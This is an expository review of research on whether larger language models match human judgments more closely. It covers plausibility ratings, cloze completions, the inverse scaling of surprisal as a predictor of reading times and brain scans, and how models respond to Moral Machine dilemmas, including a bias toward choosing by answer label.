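An explorer could hand out a parking ticket, though that would be odd. A brake couldn't, but the word "brake" is related to cars. On pairs like this, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half of the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones, an example of *inverse scaling*, in which a measure gets worse as models get larger. The steady gains on the sentences about nannies and boys therefore don't carry over to pairs in which the impossible sentence contains the word more closely related to the topic.

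People's quick expectations also depend on related words. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a visitor to an art museum who waits in a long line. Readers' expectations leaned more towards "a long painting" than "a long toothbrush", although both are impossible. But when people rate sentences, they do separate the strange from the impossible. They find it more sensible to stuff a sweater with leaves to make a pillow than to fill it with water. Sentence probability may be closer to the first kind of judgment than to the second. (Reading times measure such expectations more directly, and they show a different trend with size.)

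### Grades of plausibility inside a model

A model might distinguish odd events from impossible ones internally even if the probabilities it assigns to sentences don't reflect the difference. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such internal distinctions among four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing anyone could use.

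To find how a model represents the difference between two kinds of sentence, the study used many pairs, with one sentence of each kind, and recorded the model's internal vector at each sentence's full stop. Subtracting the vector for one kind from the vector for the other in each pair, then averaging the differences, gave a direction in the model's internal space. The study classified a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along that direction.

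In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the kinds of event as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. The directions also did better on sentences like the one about the brake. Those models therefore had information about possibility that their sentence probabilities obscured.

Lepori and colleagues then used three of the directions to predict how people would classify an event. They fitted the prediction to people's answers on other sentences and compared it with one based on sentence probability. These are results for Gemma-2-9B:

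| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The internal directions captured both people's disagreement about five days and their near-agreement about hours and years. Some of the match comes from fitting the prediction to human answers, but directions chosen at random did worse after the same fitting. There is also preliminary evidence that changing a model's activity along these directions changes the text it writes, so the model probably uses them.

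The distinctions between probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events emerged in the same order as models grew larger, as training progressed and from early layers to late ones. Models first distinguished inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle with that last distinction.

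Size seemed to matter most at about 2 billion parameters, since smaller models did much worse on new sentences. Better training may explain part of the gap, because four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, while all five larger models were recent. But the other two smaller models were also recent, with 1 billion parameters each, and they did much worse too, so size probably accounts for some of the gap.

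### When a smaller model wins

Plausibility can also mean how well a claim fits what is already known. *PROBELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024) tests this with facts added to Wikidata, a public database, after a model's training text ended. For example, the footballer Marcelo, a Brazilian who had played in Spain for years, became a Spanish citizen in July 2011. A model trained on earlier text should rate Spanish citizenship as more plausible for him than Chinese citizenship. Each model ranked the true fact against ten alternatives by probability. Its score, out of 100, averages its accuracy and two measures of ranking quality over three kinds of prompt.

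| Family | Smaller models | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35.9 (14 million), 42.5 (160 million) | 58.5 (2.8 billion) |
| OLMo | 45.1 (1 billion) | 52.5 (7 billion) |
| GPT-2 | 39.0 (124 million) | 45.5 (1.5 billion) |
| BLOOM | 30.6 (560 million) | 40.7 (7 billion) |
| LLaMA | | 40.7 (7 billion) |

Larger models did better within every family that had more than one size. But Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters beat all three 7-billion-parameter models from other families, and even its 160-million-parameter version beat BLOOM and LLaMA. Comparisons between families are less reliable because the test facts came from different dates for different families. Still, the ranking stayed fairly consistent when Yuan and colleagues gave the models the same sets of facts.

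The correct answers here are what happened later, and nobody collected human ratings. A high score means that a model made good guesses about the world, but most people might not have made the same guesses.

### Filling in the last word

A more direct comparison uses the *cloze task*, in which people complete a sentence with the word that comes to mind. Researchers can compare the share of people who give each word with the probability a model assigns to it as the next word. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) used 3,085 sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". A Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave "lot" the highest probability.

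Jacobs and colleagues checked whether models ranked the words that people had given for each sentence in the same order as people did. Across the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data, the rank correlation rose roughly with the logarithm of size. The gains shrank quickly above 410 million parameters, and the correlation was still below 0.5 at 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. More training also brought diminishing returns. The fit of the 160-million-parameter model stopped improving after about 50,000 of its 143,000 training steps.

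The 160-million-parameter model ranked people's top answer first only 28% of the time, and it tended to rank their rarer answers too high. Part of this gap may arise because pretraining teaches a model to predict what authors wrote, and authors often have something less obvious to say than volunteers asked to finish a sentence.

The noise ceiling is also below 1, because when only one or two people in a hundred give a word, its rank depends largely on chance. Without an estimate of that ceiling, it is hard to tell how much room for improvement remained at 2.8 billion parameters.

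### What a high correlation can hide

Prompted ratings from stronger models look much closer to people's. Amouyal and colleagues tested whether models could replace the volunteers who rate sentences before a psychology experiment. They gave GPT-4 examples of each rating from 1 to 7 and averaged 20 of its ratings for every sentence. On three of four datasets, the correlation between its ratings and people's was within 0.03 to 0.06 of the correlation between two halves of the human raters. The last column gives the noise ceiling after the Spearman–Brown correction.

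| Sentences | GPT-4's correlation with people | Split-half correlation | Corrected ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions ("...which eagle the hunter had shot") | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Varied structures | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Passives ("The knife had been recently sharpened") | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Simple, all plausible ("The nurse fetched the patient") | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the embedded questions, where GPT-3.5 scored only 0.52. On the simple sentences, GPT-3.5 did slightly better. The sizes of these models are secret, but the open models show that training can make up for smaller size. Falcon-40B-Instruct did about as well as an OpenAI model roughly four and a half times larger.

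The models were still poor at judging whether two sentences are equally plausible, such as one in which a nurse fetches a patient and one in which she fetches an intern. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 across all the simple sentences, but the differences between its ratings of paired sentences correlated with the differences between people's ratings at only 0.31.

A model can correlate highly with people almost entirely by making coarse distinctions. Suppose half the sentences in a test are nonsense, with average ratings near 1.5, and half are sensible, with average ratings near 6, and that ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that separates the halves but orders the sentences within each half at random would still correlate with people at about 0.95. In the 2022 study by Kauf and colleagues, the models' scores correlated with people's ratings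 at 0.59 on average for the sentences about teachers and laptops, but at only 0.17 for those about nannies and boys, where the distinctions are finer.

Models can also compress differences that people find large. Misra and colleagues rescaled their models' log-probabilities and Rosch's ratings to run from 0 to 1. Every model scored typical items above atypical ones, but by a smaller margin than people did. The size of this effect depends on the rescaling, because one extremely improbable item pushes all the others closer together. The rank correlations avoid this problem but can't measure compression.

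Models make the opposite error with events that nobody thinks could happen, drawing distinctions that don't appear in people's ratings. *Shades of Zero* (2025) compared people's ratings of how likely an event is with *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, averaged over the words that describe the event. From the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-3, surprisal predicted the ratings slightly better as model size increased, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 did no better than the 8-billion-parameter version. People rated nearly all impossible and inconceivable events close to zero, but the models gave these events widely varying surprisals. The overall correlation was still strong because the models clearly separated likely events from unlikely ones.

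Averages also don't show how much individual answers vary. Amouyal and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each sentence repeatedly, using a setting that makes a model's output more random, but its ratings still varied far less than different people's did. They suggest that each rating from a model resembles an average over many writers. If each rating averaged the ratings of N independent people, the variance would be 1/N of the human variance, so a model with a third of the human standard deviation would vary as much as averages of nine people's ratings. This would explain the narrow spread, but one model still isn't as informative as nine people, because its ratings share the same errors.

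In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), three models gave less varied word associations than 100 people did, and the models with the least variety generally gave the most typical answers. A model can thus get closer to the most common human answer while losing the range of answers that people give.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had people and models rate 240 sentences for qualities such as sarcasm, humour and use of slang. The models' ratings agreed strongly with people's, but the patterns of similarity among the ratings differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. GPT-4 came closest to people. Size made little difference to these patterns among three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, even though each larger model also came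 from a newer generation.

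## Why do larger language models predict human reading less well?

People slow down at words they don't expect, usually without noticing. Reading times therefore reflect expectations rather than stated judgments, such as plausibility ratings. They are still relevant to whether scaling makes models more human-like, because larger models often predict them less well. Researchers have looked closely for the causes of this inverse scaling.

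### From surprisal to reading times

Researchers measure how long people spend on each word of a text, either by tracking their eyes or by having them press a button to reveal each word. They then compare these reading times with each word's surprisal, here measured in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. Surprisal theory holds that words with higher surprisal take more effort to process.

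Long and rare words also take longer to read, so researchers use a regression to separate these effects:

reading time = b₀ + b₁ · length + b₂ · frequency + b₃ · surprisal + error

Researchers fit the equation once with the surprisal term and once without. The gain in log-likelihood, ΔLL, measures how much surprisal helps predict reading times. Many studies also include the surprisal of the previous word or two, because a slowdown often spills over onto the next word.

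In early studies, which used small networks, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from the button presses of 181 people reading stories and the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. On both datasets, the smallest model in each family predicted reading times best, and each larger model did worse than the one before it. The small networks from one of the earlier studies generally did worse than these models, so as models get better at predicting text, their predictions of reading times probably improve at first and then get worse.

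### Words that models predict too well

Oh and Schuler examined the words with the largest errors in predicted reading time and found that regressions based on larger models underestimated the time people spend on nouns, adjectives and especially names. After "Elvis", a large model can predict "Presley" with near certainty, but people still take extra time over names, which bring many associations to mind. The regressions also overestimated the time spent on some common words, such as conjunctions.

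A made-up example with two words shows how both errors arise. The reading times are already adjusted for word length.

| | "and" | "heron" |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 250 ms | 270 ms |
| Small model's surprisal | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| Large model's surprisal | 2 bits | 3 bits |

With the small model, a base time of 240 ms plus 5 ms per bit of surprisal predicts both reading times exactly. With the large model, the same equation predicts 255 ms for "heron", which is 15 ms too short. Raising the rate to 10 ms per bit corrects "heron" but makes the prediction for "and" 10 ms too long. The best compromise is about 8.5 ms per bit, which makes the prediction for "and" about 7 ms too long and the one for "heron" about 5 ms too short. In a real study, the base time couldn't be adjusted to suit these two words because it would also have to fit thousands of others. The large model predicts the text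 better, but its surprisal explains the reading times less well.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested whether rare words explain why larger models predict human reading less well. They sorted the words in four English datasets into fifths by frequency. As model size increased, predictions worsened most for the rarest fifth.

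They also followed the Pythia models through training. For the first 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, models of different sizes gave similar surprisals, and their fit to reading times improved. After that, all the models kept getting better at predicting rare words, especially the larger ones, and the fit declined. More data and more parameters therefore seem to worsen the fit in the same way. When the researchers limited the models to the last few dozen tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose most in the larger models, which suggests that those models make more use of distant context.

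### Memorised texts, overconfidence and split words

Large models might instead predict these words well because their training data included the test passages. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) searched two large training collections for the texts of five reading studies. Only one study had passages that appeared in full, and most of those appeared fewer than ten times.

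The team then trained three new models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. Larger models still gave a worse fit on all five datasets. When the researchers trained the models on the test passages, fit declined more steeply with size. Leakage can therefore exaggerate inverse scaling but isn't needed to produce it. The new models had only 28 to 162 million parameters, so the experiment can't show how much leakage adds to the effect in very large models.

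Overconfidence is another possible cause. A model is well calibrated if the words it gives a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg, 2023) found that larger versions of GPT-2 were generally better calibrated than smaller ones, even though their probabilities matched readers' expectations less well, as measured by reading times.

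Readers' expectations might still be less certain than an accurate model's. To test this, the team flattened the models' probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. A temperature of around 2.5 worked best, raising ΔLL by 14% to 89%. Flattening the probabilities narrowed the gap between small and large models but did not close it.

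However, most of the gain came from words that the model splits into several tokens. A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so if flattening halves the probability of every token, it adds one bit to a one-token word and three bits to a three-token word. Split words tend to be long and rare, so flattening may help mainly by adding surprisal to the words that large models predict too well. Its success is therefore weak evidence that readers are less certain. Retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that keeps every test word whole would help settle the question.

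The way models split words probably doesn't explain the effect of size itself. Lin and Schuler (2026), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, cite evidence that word splitting makes relatively little difference to the trend.

### Expectations from the last few words

Readers may also rely on much less context than large models do. An *n-gram model* estimates a word's probability from counts of short word sequences. A bigram model uses only the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two. Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that such short-range statistics largely shape reading times for ordinary text.

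Part of their argument is that readers don't always have time to work a word's meaning into their understanding of the sentence before they start preparing to leave the next word. People usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and they need at least 110 ms of that to prepare the eye movement. Readers therefore start preparing to leave the second word no more than about 450 ms after first looking at the first, when the brain is often still retrieving the first word's meaning.

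To test the idea, Michaelov and Levy first calculated surprisal from word counts in six text collections. Surprisals based on single words and bigrams (two-word sequences) correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer. They then tested three families of neural models at different points in training. The more closely a model's surprisals matched bigram surprisals, the better they matched reading times. For Pythia, these two kinds of match had a correlation of 0.99 on one dataset and 0.97 on another when reading time was measured as the time people spent on a word before first leaving it.

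These correlations don't prove that resemblance to bigrams causes the better fit, since much else changes during training. The explanation also overlaps with the one based on rare words, because a model that learns to predict a rare word like "heron" from a mention of wetlands three lines earlier also becomes less like a bigram model. And the best neural models fit reading times slightly better than raw bigram counts do, so the counts must leave out something that affects reading times.

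If readers use little context, hiding earlier words from a model should improve its fit. It did in several studies, but *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish reading in Chile, found the opposite. Cutting the context from 20 words to 3 reduced the standardised effect of surprisal from 0.073 to 0.050. The study measured total reading time on each word, including rereading, which may depend more on context than a first look does.

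Large models also make short-range predictions in their early layers. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) obtained predictions from every layer of 21 models by passing each layer's vectors straight to the output step. Predictions from early layers resembled a bigram model's and usually fitted eye movements and button presses better than the final layer's did. For the story readers, ΔLL (multiplied by 1,000) averaged 23.6 in the first fifth of the layers and 7.1 in the last fifth. At their best layers, larger models generally fitted the reading data as well as smaller ones or better.

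Large models seem to retain predictions like those of readers in their internal layers, even though later layers replace them in the output. In many of the large models, most internal layers score higher than the best final layer in the model's family. Larger models have more layers to choose from, which could inflate their best score, but a lucky choice of layer is unlikely to explain the result when most of the layers score this well.

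Results differed for the *maze task*, in which people read a sentence by choosing the word that continues it from two options. This takes longer and requires more attention to context. The models' last layers generally fitted the choice times best, as one would expect if people were using more context. Yet for the stories, larger models still fitted the times less well, even at their best layer, which readers' limited use of context can't easily explain.

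### Base models, assistants and prompts

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested whether instruction tuning makes models better predictors of reading. It evaluated 26 models, some of them instruction-tuned, on the same editorials and stories that Oh and Schuler used. Higher scores mean that surprisal improved the prediction of reading times more.

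| Model | Editorials: base | Editorials: tuned | Stories: base | Stories: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 10.3 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 8.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 9.1 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 8.5 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| OPT, 125 million | 15.7 | | 15.5 | |

Among the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, including one size not shown here, tuning improved how well surprisal predicted human reading in eight of ten comparisons. The GPT-3.5 models did worse than the GPT-3 base model in all four comparisons. The small OPT model did much better than every tuned model.

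The gains from tuning are smaller than the trend among base models would predict. Base models that predict text less well fit reading times better, and tuned models usually predict ordinary text less well than their base versions, so tuning should have improved the fit more. In 32 of 34 comparisons, which also covered two measures of the model's uncertainty about the next word, tuned models fell below the trend line for base models.

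Prompts based on the theory that people settle for a good-enough understanding of a sentence improved the fit to human reading, but small base models still did better. Asking a model directly how hard a word would be to process worked less well than using its probabilities.

### The same trend in Chinese, but not always

Most of this evidence comes from English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five models trained on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for the total time people spent on each word, averaged over the later part of training. The gain depends on the amount of data, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

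| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models predicted human reading better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedia-style passages, while mid-sized models did best on the news reports. Inverse scaling therefore doesn't hold for every kind of text, even among models trained on identical data.

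The results also limit how much the n-gram explanation can account for. As the largest model continued training, its surprisals moved away from trigram surprisals by the same amount on the novel and on the news reports. But its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by only 3% on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports.

Fiction might encourage a different kind of reading, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the four English datasets in the 2024 frequency study used the same Agatha Christie novel, and larger models generally did worse on it. Differences between the languages, the readers or the models' training could all matter, and results from one novel in Chinese aren't enough to show which do.

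### Do brain scans agree?

Brain scans can measure language processing without depending on how quickly people move their eyes or fingers. Lin and Schuler compared the surprisals of 17 models with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track blood flow in the brain. In one dataset, 78 people listened to stories, and in the other, a much smaller group read short passages. They found that surprisals from larger models fit the recordings worse in both datasets. The evidence from the smaller dataset is weaker because the trend was no longer statistically significant when they averaged the recordings across people.

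Some brain measures do not show this decline. Earlier studies found that larger models better predict the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears. In the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, the internal vectors of larger models tended to fit brain activity better than those of smaller models, though their surprisals did not.

That comparison is problematic because larger models have longer vectors, and each number in a vector becomes another predictor in the regression. The smallest OPT model supplies 768 predictors, and the 66-billion-parameter version 9,216. Even random predictors can improve a fit if there are enough of them.

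In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) measured the size of this problem on three sets of reading times and two of brain scans. Vectors from larger trained models fit the data better on three of the five datasets. But in the Pythia family, vectors from larger untrained models also fit better on four of the five. On most datasets, the advantage of trained models over untrained ones disappeared once the models reached a few billion parameters.

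Lin and colleagues describe another team that kept the number of predictors fixed and found no trend with model size. The evidence that larger models fit brain activity better is therefore weak. Training does seem to matter up to a point. One study in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues found that 100 million words of training were enough for a model to come close to its best fit with brain activity.

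### Sentences that mislead the reader

Most people stumble over "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly." They first think the boy washed the dog, and have to revise this when they reach "barked". Psychologists call this a *garden-path sentence*.

Researchers can use such sentences to test whether surprisal explains reading difficulty in general. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to estimate from ordinary sentences how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then use that rate to predict the slowdown at "barked". The prediction would match the actual slowdown if surprisal fully explained the difficulty, but Oh and Schuler note that models severely underestimate it.

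Larger models look more human-like on tests of understanding. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) showed people sentences one word at a time and then asked questions such as "Did the boy wash the dog?" They counted "yes" as wrong because the sentence doesn't say he did. People answered only 37% of these questions correctly, compared with 95% of simple ones such as whether the dog barked. People did especially badly when the mistaken reading was plausible, such as a man hunting a deer rather than a man hunting a child.

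The team gave the same questions to models from five families and compared how people and models ranked the items by difficulty. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which reflects how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Within every family, larger models ranked the items more like people did, and instruction tuning made little difference. Even small models ordered the broad types of sentence much as people did, so size mainly helped models rank items of the same type.

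A model could share people's order of difficulty without making mistakes as often. The most accurate model, o1-preview, was right 78% of the time, about twice as often as people. Models could process the whole sentence along with the question, whereas people saw each word for 400 ms and couldn't go back.

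## Do moral judgments move toward the human average with scale?

Dilemmas like the one about the car with failed brakes have no agreed right answer, unlike questions about a misread sentence. So if larger models move away from the average moral judgment, greater accuracy can't be the cause. The largest measurement of that average comes from a website about driverless cars.

### The Moral Machine

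In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. Each dilemma showed two outcomes, and visitors clicked the one they preferred. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

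Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session, 12 of which tested six preferences: for humans over pets, more characters over fewer, the young over the old, high status over low, the fit over the large, and women over men. Every dilemma also varied three other features at random: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

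For each of the nine features, the researchers calculated the *average marginal component effect*, which is the difference it makes to a group's chance of survival, averaged over all the other features. For age, it is

effect = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

People's effect for age is 0.49. One group always survives at the other's expense, so this means that people spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The effect would be 0 for someone who ignored age and 1 for someone who always spared the young.

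Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, described such dilemmas to language models in words and calculated the same nine effects from their choices. If h₁ to h₉ are people's effects and m₁ to m₉ are a model's, the distance between them is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A model that weighs all nine features exactly as the public does has a distance of 0.

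### A slow approach

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured this distance for 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. (A model that can answer with or without extended reasoning may count as two configurations.) Larger models were closer to people. With S as the number of parameters, the distance fell as

D ∝ S^−0.10

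Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore cuts the distance by about 21% (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many parameters. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and shifting it by that much in either direction would change the 1,000 to roughly 500 or 2,200.

Size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance (R² = 0.50). A model's distance typically differs from the trend by about 24%, so choosing a different model of the same size can matter as much as a tenfold change in size. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain, because a line on which every tenfold increase in size subtracts a fixed amount from the distance fitted almost as well (R² = 0.47).

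Models that reasoned before answering made moral judgments closer to people's, but the effect shrank with model size. According to the fitted coefficients, reasoning cuts the distance from human judgments by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, and makes almost no difference at 1 trillion.

Newer models' moral judgments were no closer to people's than those of older models of the same size. This is useful evidence against the idea that large models look more human-like only because they are newer. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and the estimated yearly change in distance from human judgments is uncertain, ranging from an 8% fall to a 14% rise.

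### Further away than a coin flip

An exponent shows how quickly models approach people, but not how close they are. The human effects give reference points for judging that distance. Rounded, they are 0.6 for humans over pets, 0.65 for more characters (when one group has four more), 0.49 for age, 0.35 for crossing legally, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness, 0.1 each for women and pedestrians, and 0.06 for staying on course.

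A model that answers at random has zero for all nine effects, so its distance from humans is the square root of the sum of the squared human effects, which is between 1.1 and 1.2 allowing for rounding. The table compares this distance with those on Takemoto's trend line and those of two other imaginary models.

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Always follows the majority on the six main preferences | 1.6 |
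| Trend line, 0.27 billion parameters | 1.57 |
| Trend line, 1 billion | 1.39 |
| Random answers | 1.1–1.2 |
| Trend line, 10 billion | 1.11 |
| Trend line, 100 billion | 0.89 |
| Trend line, 1,000 billion | 0.71 |
| Matches people, but ignores age, status, fitness and gender | 0.6 |

By this measure, a typical model with 1 billion parameters is less human-like than random answers. The trend line reaches the level of random answers somewhere between 5 and 12 billion parameters. At 1 trillion parameters, models have closed a little over a third of the gap between random answers and human ones. If the trend continued, halving the remaining gap would take about a quadrillion parameters.

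The last row suggests one reason large models might stop short of the human average. Awad and colleagues point out that German guidelines for driverless cars forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, although the public strongly favours the young. A model that followed this rule but otherwise matched people would still have a distance of 0.6. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from a principle that developers want their models to follow.

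### Choosing by label

Small models do worse than chance, which is odd because a model that understood nothing about the dilemmas should have effects near zero. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a likely explanation in the scenarios that Takemoto generated for the 2024 study. The prompt labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the features were unevenly spread between them. For example, choosing Case 1 spared the older group about three times as often as the younger one, and pets three times as often as humans.

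A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the old and pets, with effects of about −0.5 each. It would also seem to favour men, large groups, the fit and people of high status. Its distance from people on the six main preferences alone would be about 1.6. Always answering "Case 2" would reverse all six effects and happen to give almost the same distance. With balanced scenarios, either habit would produce effects of zero on these preferences.

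Some small models behave like this. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. They then balanced the scenarios and gave four open models the same dilemmas in 16 formats, varying details such as labels, order and punctuation.

| Model | Answers that changed, "Case" labels | Answers that changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 formats |
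|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg conclude from the low figures in the last column that the models can't reason reliably about such dilemmas. But a model that guessed would give the same answer in all 16 formats only 0.003% of the time, so the largest model's choices clearly depend on the content of the dilemma.

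Moral judgments depend on some features of a dilemma more than others. Using dilemmas whose two options differed in only one feature, the researchers compared a model's answers to the original prompt and two altered versions. Guessing would produce at least one disagreement among the three answers 75% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate was 16% for humans versus pets, 22% for more versus fewer lives, 59% for age and 70% for gender. Its answers were fairly stable on species and numbers, but its inconsistency on gender was close to what guessing would produce.

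Takemoto's 2026 study follows the procedure of the earlier ones. If it kept their uneven scenarios, part of the trend with size comes from larger models reading the dilemma instead of answering by label. That would help explain why reasoning helps small models most, since a model that has to discuss the dilemma first is less likely to answer by label. Larger models would still be more human-like, because people read the dilemmas too, but the trend would be weak evidence of whether models are learning the finer weights that people give to age or status. Rerunning the 75 configurations on balanced scenarios would show how much of the trend remains.

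### Principles taken too far

A model can also be far from people because it is too consistent. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and law-abiding pedestrians over law-breaking ones more strongly than people do. The imaginary model in the first row of the table is the extreme case. It agrees with most people on all six main preferences, yet it is further from them than random answers are, because people's effects are well below 1.

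Scoring models on individual answers would rank them differently, because it favours models that always side with the majority. In dilemmas about age, a model that always spares the young matches about 75% of people's choices, while one that spares them as often as people do matches only 62%.

Some people may have equally firm preferences. A person who always spares the young also has an effect of 1, and the public's 0.49 could be the average of such people and others who care less about age. Each session has 13 dilemmas, too few to measure most individuals' effects well enough to show how far a typical person is from the average. A large model at 0.71 could be closer to that average than many people are.

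*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models and found that many put too much weight on particular principles. Among the open models, larger ones made moral choices closer to people's, which fits the later trend. But updating a model did not reliably bring its choices closer, so a developer can improve a model in other ways without making its moral choices more like the public's.

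Nearly all of this evidence comes from assistants. Takemoto preferred instruction-tuned models for the 2026 study because base models often fail to answer such prompts usefully. The trend therefore combines the effects of size and post-training. It is also less certain at the largest sizes because the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. In the 2024 study, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave a usable answer to about 80% of the dilemmas, but the 13-billion-parameter version answered almost none, so Takemoto left it out. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), when ChatGPT or Claude declined to judge a dilemma, the researchers told it to pick one of the options. Both studies show what a model chooses when it has to choose, which may differ from how it responds to a user.

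### Whose average?

The human vector is an average over very different places. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their nine effects and found three clusters:

- **Western**, with North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern**, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern**, with Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

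The preferences for the young and for people of high status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also show a stronger preference for women and a weaker preference for humans over pets. In countries with more economic inequality, people give more weight to status, and in countries with stronger legal institutions, they are less willing to spare pedestrians who cross illegally.

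A model can move closer to the global average without moving closer to every country's average. Suppose the effect for age is 0.6 in one country and 0.3 in another of equal weight, so the average is 0.45. A model that moves from 0.3 to 0.45 reaches the average and gets closer to the first country, but it no longer matches the second. The average also gives some places more weight than others because visitors chose to take part, and Takemoto notes that most came from Western countries. The trend with model size could look different if researchers measured the distance to each cluster separately.

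Within countries, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion had little effect on the nine preferences among the nearly 500,000 visitors who described themselves. None of these traits reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, though men did so less strongly.

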